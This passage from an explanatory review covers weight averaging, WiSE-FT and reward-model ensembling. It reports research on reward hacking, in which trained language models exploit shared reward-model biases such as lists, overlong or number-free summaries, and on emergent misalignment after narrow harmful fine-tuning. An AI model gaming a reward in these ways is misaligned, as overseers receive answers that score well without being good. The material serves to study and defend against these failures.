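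Error rates on most CheckList tests fell slightly or stayed the same. Averaging helped most seeds on negation but made two worse. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the models kept distinct biases.

On the film-genre test, all the models had trouble with sentences that call a horror film terrifying or scary, which is praise in that genre. Averaging did not solve this, and agreement on mistakes rose more on this test than on any other. Greater agreement between seeds can therefore mean that they make the same mistakes more consistently.

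With four seeds, averaging seemed to increase agreement on the review sentences from 0.23 to 0.36, but most of this increase disappeared when Khurana and colleagues added five more. Other studies of seed variation that use three or four runs can easily be misleading in the same way.

CheckList comes closer than average accuracy to measuring which rule a model follows, because each test targets a particular ability. But Khurana and colleagues did not average weights across seeds, so their study does not show how a soup of the ten runs would behave.

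### Do more varied runs make better soups?

Runs with different settings can differ more than runs with different seeds. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the changes that two fine-tuning runs made to the pretrained weights. The wider the angle, the more the averaged model tended to improve on the mean accuracy of the two models.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They merged all 2,415 pairs from the 70 CLIP runs, using a method that moves the average back towards the pretrained model when the two runs' updates conflict. Many merged models did worse than the better model in their pair on both ImageNet and its variants. Those that improved on both tended to come from runs with similar updates.

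The two studies used different merging methods and baselines. Merging a good run with a bad one can easily beat their mean accuracy and still be less accurate than the good run. Runs that differ only in seed are often similar in quality and direction, so averaging them is relatively safe but may gain less.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also built a soup that starts with the best run on ImageNet and adds only runs with similar updates. It did about as well as the greedy soup without using validation data to choose the other runs. But this method would tend to exclude a run that had learned something unusual, and if most runs rely on a proxy, that run may be the one worth keeping.

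### Soups in 2026

In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) made runs more varied by adding a stage of training without labels before the usual fine-tuning. They used four methods for this stage, such as having the model fill in hidden parts of images. They then fine-tuned each resulting model at four learning rates and averaged the weights.

| | ImageNet | Corrupted images, ImageNet-C | Corrupted images, LAION-C |
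|---|---|---|---|
| Best run for the ordinary soup | 79.1% | 28.7% | 18.7% |
| Ordinary uniform soup | 79.1% | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Uniform soup with varied unlabelled training | 79.1% | 32.3% | 22.9% |
| Output ensemble of the same varied runs | 80.5% | 31.4% | 20.8% |

The soups gained most on images with artificial corruptions and hardly anything on ordinary ones. This fits Ramé and colleagues' theory that averaging helps when inputs look unusual. Using unlabelled corrupted images in the extra stage gave further gains, but a developer would need examples of the new inputs in advance. Fuller and colleagues measured average accuracy and did not isolate the effect of the seed. None of the results in the table come from a test in which a shortcut points to the wrong answer.

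Training many runs takes a lot of compute, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried to get the benefits of a soup from a single run. Their method, MonoSoup, splits each layer's fine-tuning update into a few strong directions and many weak ones, then scales the two parts separately. Both scaling factors are at most 1, so MonoSoup partly undoes fine-tuning.

The automatic version of MonoSoup raised accuracy on the variants from 36.7% to 42.8% for the CLIP run that had done worst on them, but only from 50.7% to 50.9% for the run that had done best. This narrowed the gap between the two runs from 14 points to 8. The run with the best ImageNet accuracy, which a developer would normally choose, improved from 48.0% to 48.9% on the variants, still below the greedy soup's 50.7%. MonoSoup therefore matched the greedy soup only when it started from a run that was already good on the variants.

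The same study includes a small test on language models. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three different training settings. On two harder versions of a school mathematics test, merging two of the runs gave scores 0.4 to 1.4 points above the better member. MonoSoup improved single runs by 0.7 to 1.9 points. (The paper's text gives a gain of 9.2 points, which matches the improvement over the pretrained model, so most of it comes from fine-tuning.)

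These are average scores for runs with different settings, so they don't show how much a language model's behaviour varies with the seed or which rule the merged models learned.

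## Does mixing in the pretrained model's weights bring back the intended rule?

A soup can only combine what the fine-tuning runs have learned, so it may not restore an ability that all of them lost. The pretrained model may still have that ability. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) to recover it by mixing the pretrained weights, θ₀, with the fine-tuned weights, θ₁. The mixed weights are θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁, where α is between 0 and 1.

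### Halfway back to CLIP

WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task. CLIP can, because it learned to match pictures with captions. To classify a photo without fine-tuning, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the one that CLIP matches best to the photo. CLIP's encodings of these captions also serve as the classifier's starting weights, so there is a working model at α = 0. BERT's classifier for MNLI starts from random weights, so there is no working model at α = 0.

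Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested values of α in steps of 0.05 on ImageNet and five variants of it. The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models. ImageNet-A, one of the variants, consists of photos that an older network misclassified.

| α | ImageNet | Mean of five variants | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 68.3% | 58.1% | 49.8% |
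| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% | 54.6% |
| 0.40 | 80.5% | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| 0.50 | 81.7% | 63.0% | 52.2% |
| 0.70 | 82.6% | 60.6% | 47.4% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% | 36.7% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points and lowered it on the variants by 4.3 points. The model at α = 0.5 kept all of the ImageNet gain and did better on the variants than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned model. Picking one of those two models at random for each image, with equal probability, would give only about 56% on the variants.

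Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when a developer knows nothing about the new inputs. In their ImageNet experiments with CLIP, this value came within about half a point of the best average accuracy on the variants. A developer can try other values without retraining, but needs suitable test data to compare them. Accuracy on ImageNet peaks at about α = 0.7, where accuracy on the variants is almost three points below its peak. Choosing α with in-distribution validation data therefore favours in-distribution accuracy, as it does with greedy soups.

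A halfway mixture does not always beat the pretrained model. BASIC-L, a stronger model of the same general kind, scored 84.1% on the variants before fine-tuning, 76.3% after it, and 83.4% with the halfway mixture (α = 0.5).

These gains differ from those of the seed ensembles that Abe and colleagues studied. Those ensembles did no better on shifted images than their ordinary accuracy predicted, whereas pretrained CLIP does much better. Fine-tuning removes part of that advantage and WiSE-FT restores it, so the extra robustness comes from pretraining on varied data. But the figures are again average accuracies, and none of the five variants tests a known shortcut against the intended rule.

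### When the fine-tuned model is too confident

If a developer fine-tunes only the last layer, interpolating the weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues used this simpler case to study why the mixture works. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the pretrained model on most of the variants. Each model therefore tended to determine the mixture's prediction on the images it handled better.

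This balance can break down when the whole network is fine-tuned. Lin and colleagues found that the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 classified only 37% of ImageNet-A correctly, though its average confidence exceeded 70%. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well. The fine-tuned model's overconfidence explains why it often outweighed the pretrained model in the mixture, even where only the pretrained model was right.

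Their feature-counting model shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose two models each use two invariant features and three shortcuts, and one model's scores are more than five times as large as the other's. When all three shortcuts in the model with larger scores point to the same wrong class, that class leads by one feature. That lead outweighs five of the other model's features, so the other model cannot correct the mistake even if all five of its features point to the right class. With p = 0.9, the mixture's accuracy falls from 0.973 to about 0.935.

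Lin and colleagues' remedy, BANG (balanced averaging), uses two existing training techniques to make the fine-tuned model less confident before the weights are mixed. *Label smoothing* lowers the target probability for the right class from 1 to, for example, 0.8 and spreads the rest over the other classes. *Mixup* trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

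With both techniques, BANG scored 81.6% on ImageNet and 64.9% on the variants, compared with 63.0% on the variants for ordinary WiSE-FT. The techniques also improved the fine-tuned model on its own, from 53.8% to 56.6% on the variants, so the gain might have been unrelated to confidence. But Lin and colleagues almost matched BANG by dividing an ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging, which suggests that confidence accounts for most of the gain.

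Lowering the fine-tuned model's confidence gives the pretrained model more influence. This is useful only where the pretrained model has the better rule.

### The effect on differences between seeds

Suppose two runs with different seeds start from the same θ₀ and end at θ₁ and θ₂. After mixing each with the pretrained model, the difference between their weights is

[(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁] − [(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₂] = α · (θ₁ − θ₂)

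The pretrained part cancels, so the distance between the runs shrinks by a factor of α. If the output changes roughly linearly with the weights in this region, then

f(x; θ(α)) ≈ (1 − α) · f(x; θ₀) + α · f(x; θ₁)

Only the second term depends on the seed, so mixing multiplies the standard deviation of the output across seeds by α and the variance by α². At α = 0.5 the variance falls to a quarter, as it would in an output ensemble of four independent runs, but the mixed model takes no more compute to run than a single fine-tuned model.

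An ensemble leaves the mean output where it was, whereas mixing moves it towards the pretrained model's output. Let b₀ be the difference between the right output and the pretrained model's, b₁ the difference between the right output and the runs' mean, and v the variance across runs. The expected squared error is approximately

[(1 − α) · b₀ + α · b₁]² + α² · v

For example, suppose the right output for an input is 1, and any output above 0.5 counts as a right answer. The fine-tuned runs' outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. The table shows the effect of mixing them at α = 0.5 with two different pretrained models.

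| | Mean output | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | Runs that answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned runs alone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Mixed with a pretrained model that outputs 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Mixed with a pretrained model that outputs 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.57 | under 1% |

Mixing halves the spread in both cases. In the last row, it does so by making nearly every run wrong.

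The closest experiment varied training settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten epochs with two learning rates, one ten times the other. Accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 on the variants. Interpolating a run trained at the larger learning rate with the pretrained model gave models at least as good, on ImageNet and the variants together, as those from any other setting they tried. A poor choice of settings therefore did much less harm. However, this comparison did not isolate the effect of the seed or directly test the calculated α² reduction. The linear formula is exact when only the last layer is fine-tuned, but such runs don't offer a useful test either, because they end up almost identical anyway.

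### Letting two runs set the amount of mixing

WiSE-FT uses the same α for every layer. Model Stock, the method with which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged pairs of CLIP runs, sets the amount separately for each layer. Jang and colleagues proposed it in 2024. It measures the cosine c of the angle between the two runs' updates (the changes from the pretrained weights). It then adds a fraction λ of the average update to the pretrained weights:

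λ = 2c / (1 + c)

If the updates point the same way, c = 1 and Model Stock keeps the whole average. If they are perpendicular, c = 0 and it returns to the pretrained weights. At c = 0.5, it keeps two thirds of the average.

A simple model of seed variation leads to the same formula. Suppose each update is the sum of a part s that both runs share and a part that depends on the seed, and that these parts are all perpendicular. Let S be the squared length of the shared part and N that of each seed-dependent part. Then c = S/(S + N). Averaging two runs halves the squared length of the seed-dependent part, and the multiple of the average update that comes closest to s is S/(S + N/2), which equals 2c/(1 + c).

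Model Stock therefore estimates what the two runs have in common. If both learned the same proxy, the estimate includes it. If only one learned the intended rule, the estimate discards part of what that run learned and moves towards whatever rule the pretrained model follows.

### A bad or ignorant starting point

In Lin and colleagues' theory, combining a model with a weak one can make it worse. With p = 0.9, a model that uses 5 invariant features and 20 shortcuts has t = 1.57, where t is a quantity that rises with accuracy. Combining it with a model that has 20 different shortcuts and no invariant features lowers t to 1.42. If the second model also has one invariant feature of its own, t is 1.58, very slightly higher than for the first model alone. By this calculation, even a poor pretrained model can help, provided that the shortcuts fail independently. A pretrained model whose shortcut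 always gives the wrong answer in the new setting is a worse choice to combine with.

The box experiment by Lubana and colleagues is close to that case. The original network and the one fine-tuned with a small learning rate both relied on the box, so mixing their weights would probably not remove the shortcut. However, Lubana and colleagues were studying a different question.

If a run does abandon the pretrained model's rule, its weights may end up too far from the pretrained weights for mixing to work. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a fine-tuning method after which a middle value of α was no longer close to the best. The paper suggests that the new weights had left the low-loss region around the pretrained model. It instead builds an ordinary WiSE-FT model first and trains the new model to imitate its outputs.

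A pretrained model may also be no use on the task. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), CLIP without fine-tuning did about as well as guessing on Camelyon, where the task is to decide whether an image of tissue shows a tumour. It scored 50.5% in-distribution and 51.6% OOD.

But mixing can still help when accuracy before fine-tuning is poor. Wortsman and colleagues tested it on two datasets where CLIP did badly. The task in FMoW is to identify what a satellite image shows, and the task in iWildCam is to identify the animal in a photo from an automatic camera. The iWildCam figures are F1 scores averaged over the species.

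| Test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, in-distribution accuracy | 28.0% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region, OOD | 23.8% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| iWildCam, in-distribution F1 | 15.1% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| iWildCam, F1 at new locations | 15.5% | 39.9% | 46.1% |

Both tasks have many classes, so even these low pretrained scores are well above chance. CLIP evidently had some relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning may have damaged part of it. The best α also depends on how much the fine-tuned model has learned. In experiments with only a few labelled examples per class, values of α that kept the weights close to the pretrained model's worked best with one example per class, and larger values worked better as the number of examples grew.

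### Which end of the line has the safe behaviour?

Fine-tuning often starts from a language model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests, and it can weaken those refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) applies the WiSE-FT formula to mix the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained original. The paper reports that this limits the loss of safety and preserves performance on the new task, without additional data.

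In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), the fine-tuning is itself the safety training, so the safe behaviour is at α = 1. Raising α above 1 can make the model even safer, while moving back towards the starting point would probably undo some of the training. The α² calculation also applies when α > 1, so at α = 1.5 the differences between seeds would have 2.25 times their original variance.

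The same study interpolates between models with different kinds of safety training, including training on human preferences between answers. Attacks meant to bypass the safety training succeeded less often as the weights moved from the weaker method's model toward the stronger one's, and accuracy on ordinary inputs held up. The change was gradual, so a model near the weaker end remained nearly as easy to attack as the weaker model.

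A harder case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when asked for everyday advice. Direct tests of interpolation after this kind of fine-tuning are hard to find. There is better evidence on a related approach, which keeps the model close to the original during training.

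### Holding the run back during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on four harmful datasets. One of their defences adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · KL(new model, original model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities depart from the original model's on the training examples. As in WiSE-FT, the original model is the reference, and Kaczér and colleagues assume it is safe.

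They then asked the models 24 general questions and had another language model rate the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent. They also tested each model on questions like those in its training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers with λ = 0.1.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Similar questions, no penalty | Similar questions, penalty |
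|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by 90 to 92%. It also reduced the behaviour in the training data, which is useful if the goal is a harmless model but here also indicates how much the penalty interferes with learning. The trade-off varied with the dataset. For insecure code, a weaker penalty of 0.03 cut general misalignment to 0.5% and left the trained behaviour almost intact. For legal advice, the same penalty left general misalignment at 18.4%.

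Kaczér and colleagues also tested tasks defined only by the fine-tuning data. They invented arithmetic problems in which the operators exchange meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication and the original model's usual rule is wrong. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored between 30% and 38% on the three versions with changed meanings. With the penalty, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as the original model. On problems with the usual meanings, the penalized model scored 48%, compared with 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

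Not every new task conflicts with the original model in this way. On questions about Faroese texts, the original model gave no exactly correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%. Conflict with an established rule may therefore matter more than lack of experience with the task. These results are for the penalty rather than interpolation, but WiSE-FT would pull the redefined arithmetic towards the same wrong rule.

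Most of these scores come from single runs. In a side experiment, Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics, with three seeds per setting.

| Penalty λ | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 2.9 points |
| 0.1 | 87.7% | 0.5 points |
| 0.3 | 78.3% | 2.9 points |
| 1.0 | 61.3% | 2.4 points |

The original model scored 66.3%. A small penalty seems to have made the runs more alike, but a larger one did not, and three seeds are too few to establish a pattern. The decline in mean accuracy is much clearer.

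Other constraints interfere less with learning. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by adding 5% of harmless examples to the training data, choosing those to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment by about 94% on average, and the model still learned the redefined arithmetic. By contrast, penalizing changes in the model's internal activations had almost no effect on misalignment, so whether staying close to the original model helps depends on how one measures closeness.

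*BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains fine-tuning more selectively. It identifies a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour, then discourages changes that strengthen them during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the intended task. But with prolonged fine-tuning the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers.

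## What happened when reward models were ensembled and averaged?

A *reward model* is a language model fine-tuned to score answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train other language models, which then start writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Models from separate fine-tuning runs tend to give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have tried ensembling reward models and averaging their weights.

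### Optimizing against a learned score

The training data usually consist of comparisons in which a person has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives prompt x and answer y a score r(x, y), and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

For example, if one answer scores two points higher than the other, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

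A developer can use the scores without further training through *best-of-n*, which has a language model write n answers and returns the one that scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 64 answers are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The average error of a randomly chosen answer is zero, but the top-scoring answer is overrated by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes which answers the model writes. The reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call *overoptimization* or *reward hacking*.

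Averaging cannot cancel errors that all the reward models share. These errors are more dangerous in reward modeling than in ordinary classification because training steers the policy toward answers that every reward model in the ensemble overrates.

### Equal accuracy, different favourites

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how far reward models diverge. They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. For each task they then fine-tuned every pretrained model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. There were three tasks:

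- *TL;DR*: summarize a Reddit post. People had compared pairs of summaries.
- *Helpfulness*: write an assistant's next reply in a conversation. People had compared pairs of replies.
- *XSum/NLI*: summarize a news article without adding anything the article does not support. The reward model is a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

The table gives results for the largest reward models, with about 3 billion parameters. "Same top answer" means that two reward models picked the same answer from a set.

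| | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 69.2 ± 0.6% |
| Same top answer of 16, same pretrained model | 56.7% | 54.7% |
| Same top answer of 16, different pretrained models | 40.0% | 43.6% |
| Same top answer of 32, same pretrained model | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Same top answer of 32, different pretrained models | 32.3% | 34.5% |

Reward models may choose different answers that are about equally good, so their scores are more informative than their choices. When one reward model picked the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, its own average score was 2.21 points higher than for a single summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 1.68 when scored by those fine-tuned from other pretrained models. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore reveals less than half as much overrating as changing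 the pretraining seed. Even 1.68 may overstate the improvement, because all 25 reward models were trained on the same human comparisons.

Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more about how to rank answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### Mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ of k reward models:

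- *Mean*: (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- *Worst-case*: the lowest of the k scores
- *Uncertainty-weighted*: the mean minus w times the variance of the k scores, where w is a constant that the developer chooses

The invented example below uses five reward models and w = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
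| B, bad, overrated by one model | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| C, bad, overrated by all models | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks B above A, and the two cautious scores avoid this mistake. All three methods rank C first.

Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score any run gives an answer, so one run that scores the answer correctly is enough to stop the ensemble from overrating it. In a majority vote, runs that follow the intended rule would lose if they were in the minority. The drawback of worst-case scoring is that one run can also block a good answer by underrating it.

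Taking the lowest score among the runs is meaningful only if their scores are on the same scale. Human comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to a prompt, so a reward model could add 3 to all its scores for one prompt and still make the same predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent such shifts with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

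### An artificial judge with random errors

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the answers' true quality. They used it to compare pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Most of the results below are for ensembles whose members have 44 million parameters.

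Best-of-n sampling chose from up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped labels. Selecting by worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score showed no overoptimization with either set of labels, but selecting by the mean score did overoptimize when labels were flipped.

The ensembles did less well under reinforcement learning. The two cautious scores reduced overoptimization, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it, which did not noticeably reduce quality. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

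With flipped labels, the variance among the five scores grew during training to roughly 2.5 times its initial value when the language model trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times with the uncertainty-weighted score. Training on the mean had apparently pushed the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

### Human judges and different pretraining seeds

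Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got weaker results. They formed ensembles of five reward models that differed in either their fine-tuning or pretraining seeds. A larger T5 reward model then scored the answers. The table gives the share of prompts for which it scored the best-of-n answer higher than one from the starting model, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness. A single reward model averaged 85.3% on TL;DR and 77.9% on Helpfulness.

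| Combined score | TL;DR, fine-tuning seeds | TL;DR, pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, fine-tuning seeds | Helpfulness, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Worst-case | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Changing the pretraining seed helped more than changing only the fine-tuning seed, but it requires pretraining five models. The plain mean ranked first in every column. Cautious ways of combining the scores did slightly better only with smaller reward models on TL;DR.

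The limits of ensembling were clearer in reinforcement learning. The next table covers Helpfulness with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters). It shows the larger T5 judge's average score after training on a single reward model or on the mean of five, as the KL penalty λ weakens.

| λ | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
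| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced quality with a single reward model, but not with either ensemble. At 0.025, quality collapsed with the ensemble whose members differed in fine-tuning seed and declined with the ensemble whose members differed in pretraining seed. A more varied ensemble allowed more optimization before quality fell.

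With the largest reward models, the T5 judge gave even the single model high scores at these penalties. But that judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models and might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues so also used PaLM 2, a large Google language model that was not trained on those comparisons, to pick the better answer. Its choices confirmed that the ensembles did better, but also revealed more reward hacking than the T5 scores had.

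### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific ways in which the trained models' answers had become strange. They found five that the ensembles did not prevent, even with different pretraining seeds:

- On Helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the human comparisons it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
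- On TL;DR, summaries roughly doubled in length.
- They also copied more, with the longest passage taken from the post roughly doubling.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers.

The XSum/NLI exploits work because a short, vague summary makes few claims that the article might not support. All the reward models rewarded this strategy, and ensembling brought only small gains on that task, regardless of which seed varied.

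In the human data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but much shorter than those the trained models wrote. The reward models had apparently all learned that longer is better and applied that rule to summaries far longer than any they had seen. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which makes the ensemble look confident.

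The published curves for these exploits use the mean of the members' scores, which Eisenstein and colleagues treat as representative. Using the lowest score instead might have limited the lists somewhat if two of the members rewarded them less, but it could not have helped where every member's score rose with the exploit.

### Why the two studies disagree

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their more negative conclusion to using real preference data. Coste and colleagues used an artificial setup, which probably favoured ensembles in two ways.

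The artificial judge's scores counted as correct by definition. If it overrated long answers, a reward model that learned to favour length would not be counted as wrong. The results therefore could not reveal a fault that the judge and all the reward models shared.

The added label errors were also random. A flipped label does not consistently favour long answers or lists, so a reward model can fit it only by memorizing details of that example, and different runs may memorize different details. Averaging is good at removing such errors. Human annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as judging by length or politeness, and every run can learn those.

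Eisenstein and colleagues also trained for longer, running 20,000 steps at each penalty, which gave the language model more opportunity to learn exploits. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps and measured quality along the way.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

*WARM* (weight averaged reward models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) builds what amounts to a uniform soup of reward models. The runs share a pretrained language model and a scoring layer trained on its own beforehand, but differ in data order, learning rate and similar settings. Some also start from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning of that model.

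Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on TL;DR and had another large language model, PaLM-L, choose the better summary in each training pair. On unfamiliar summaries, averaging two reward models' weights was about as accurate as averaging their scores. When the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the score average did. It was also more accurate on unfamiliar summaries, though by less than a percentage point.

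The proposed explanation uses a simplified model in which each run learns a feature with probability p. When a run learns the feature, its lower layers extract it and its scoring layer gives it weight. In an output ensemble of many runs, a fraction p of the runs use the feature, so it counts with strength p. In a weight average, the lower layers extract the feature at strength p and the scoring layer weights it by p, so it counts with strength p².

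| Share of runs that learned the feature | Strength in output ensemble | Strength in weight average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The 0.25 in the second row matches the quarter strength in the earlier example of two wide networks computing |x|. Memorizing a swapped label depends on accidental details that differ from run to run, so p is small and squaring it nearly removes the memorized error.

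Ramé and colleagues expect the features that all runs learn to be the ones that generalize. That is often true, but all 100 BERT runs relied on matching words, which does not generalize reliably. The same squaring would also suppress a correct feature that few runs learn. If every reward model uses length and only 30% also check whether a summary is accurate, accuracy counts 30% as much as length in an output ensemble and 9% as much in a weight average. Weight averaging may therefore be worse than output ensembling when few runs learn the intended rule.

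In reinforcement learning, a language model trained with WARM's average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model, with PaLM-L as the judge. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise peak quality, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. PaLM-L had also labelled the training data, so this win rate would also not reveal any fault in PaLM-L's own preferences.

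The comparison with output ensembles rests on less evidence. Ramé and colleagues trained against an ensemble of only two reward models, because larger ensembles took too much computation. Quality collapsed early and stayed well below what WARM achieved by averaging the weights of two reward models. They did not test whether a larger output ensemble would have matched WARM.

The WARM paper acknowledges that the method would probably reproduce a bias towards long summaries if every run had it. WARM also cannot combine reward models with different pretraining, which was the more useful kind of variety in the T5 experiments, and it gives no measure of disagreement between the models to subtract from the score.

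*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared all these methods on reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. Its own method trains several copies of the reward model's feed-forward layers within one run, then merges them into a single network. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons generally scored the resulting answers higher than those from WARM or from ensembles using any of the three combined scores. Quality still declined after its peak. The baselines were also weak. On one set of human comparisons, the single reward model was right 44.6% of the time and the mean of four was right 55.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

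### How fast averaging approaches the true reward

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that averaging the scores of enough reward models solves the problem under one strong condition. They consider reinforcement learning that reaches its exact optimum for a KL penalty λ. The trained model then writes answer y with a probability proportional to

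π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability. Overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its weight in this formula by e^(0.5/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 0.5 and 148 at λ = 0.1. This is why weak penalties make errors in the score so much more harmful.

The theorem covers averaging the scores of n independently drawn reward models. It assumes that scores are bounded and that, for every prompt and answer, the expected score of a randomly drawn reward model equals the true reward. As n grows, the expected quality of the trained model's answers then approaches what training on the true reward would give, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof first shows that the gap is at most a constant times the typical (root-mean-square) error of the averaged score. For independent errors with standard deviation s, that error is s/√n, so averaging 100 reward models gives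 a tenth of the error of using one.

Averaging does not remove a bias b that all the reward models share. With b = 0.5 and s = 1 in the earlier error formula, the typical error falls from 1.12 for one reward model to 0.67 for five and 0.54 for 25, but it never falls below 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. The lists and overlong summaries in the T5 experiments are cases that do not meet their condition.

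### Disagreement does not reveal shared errors

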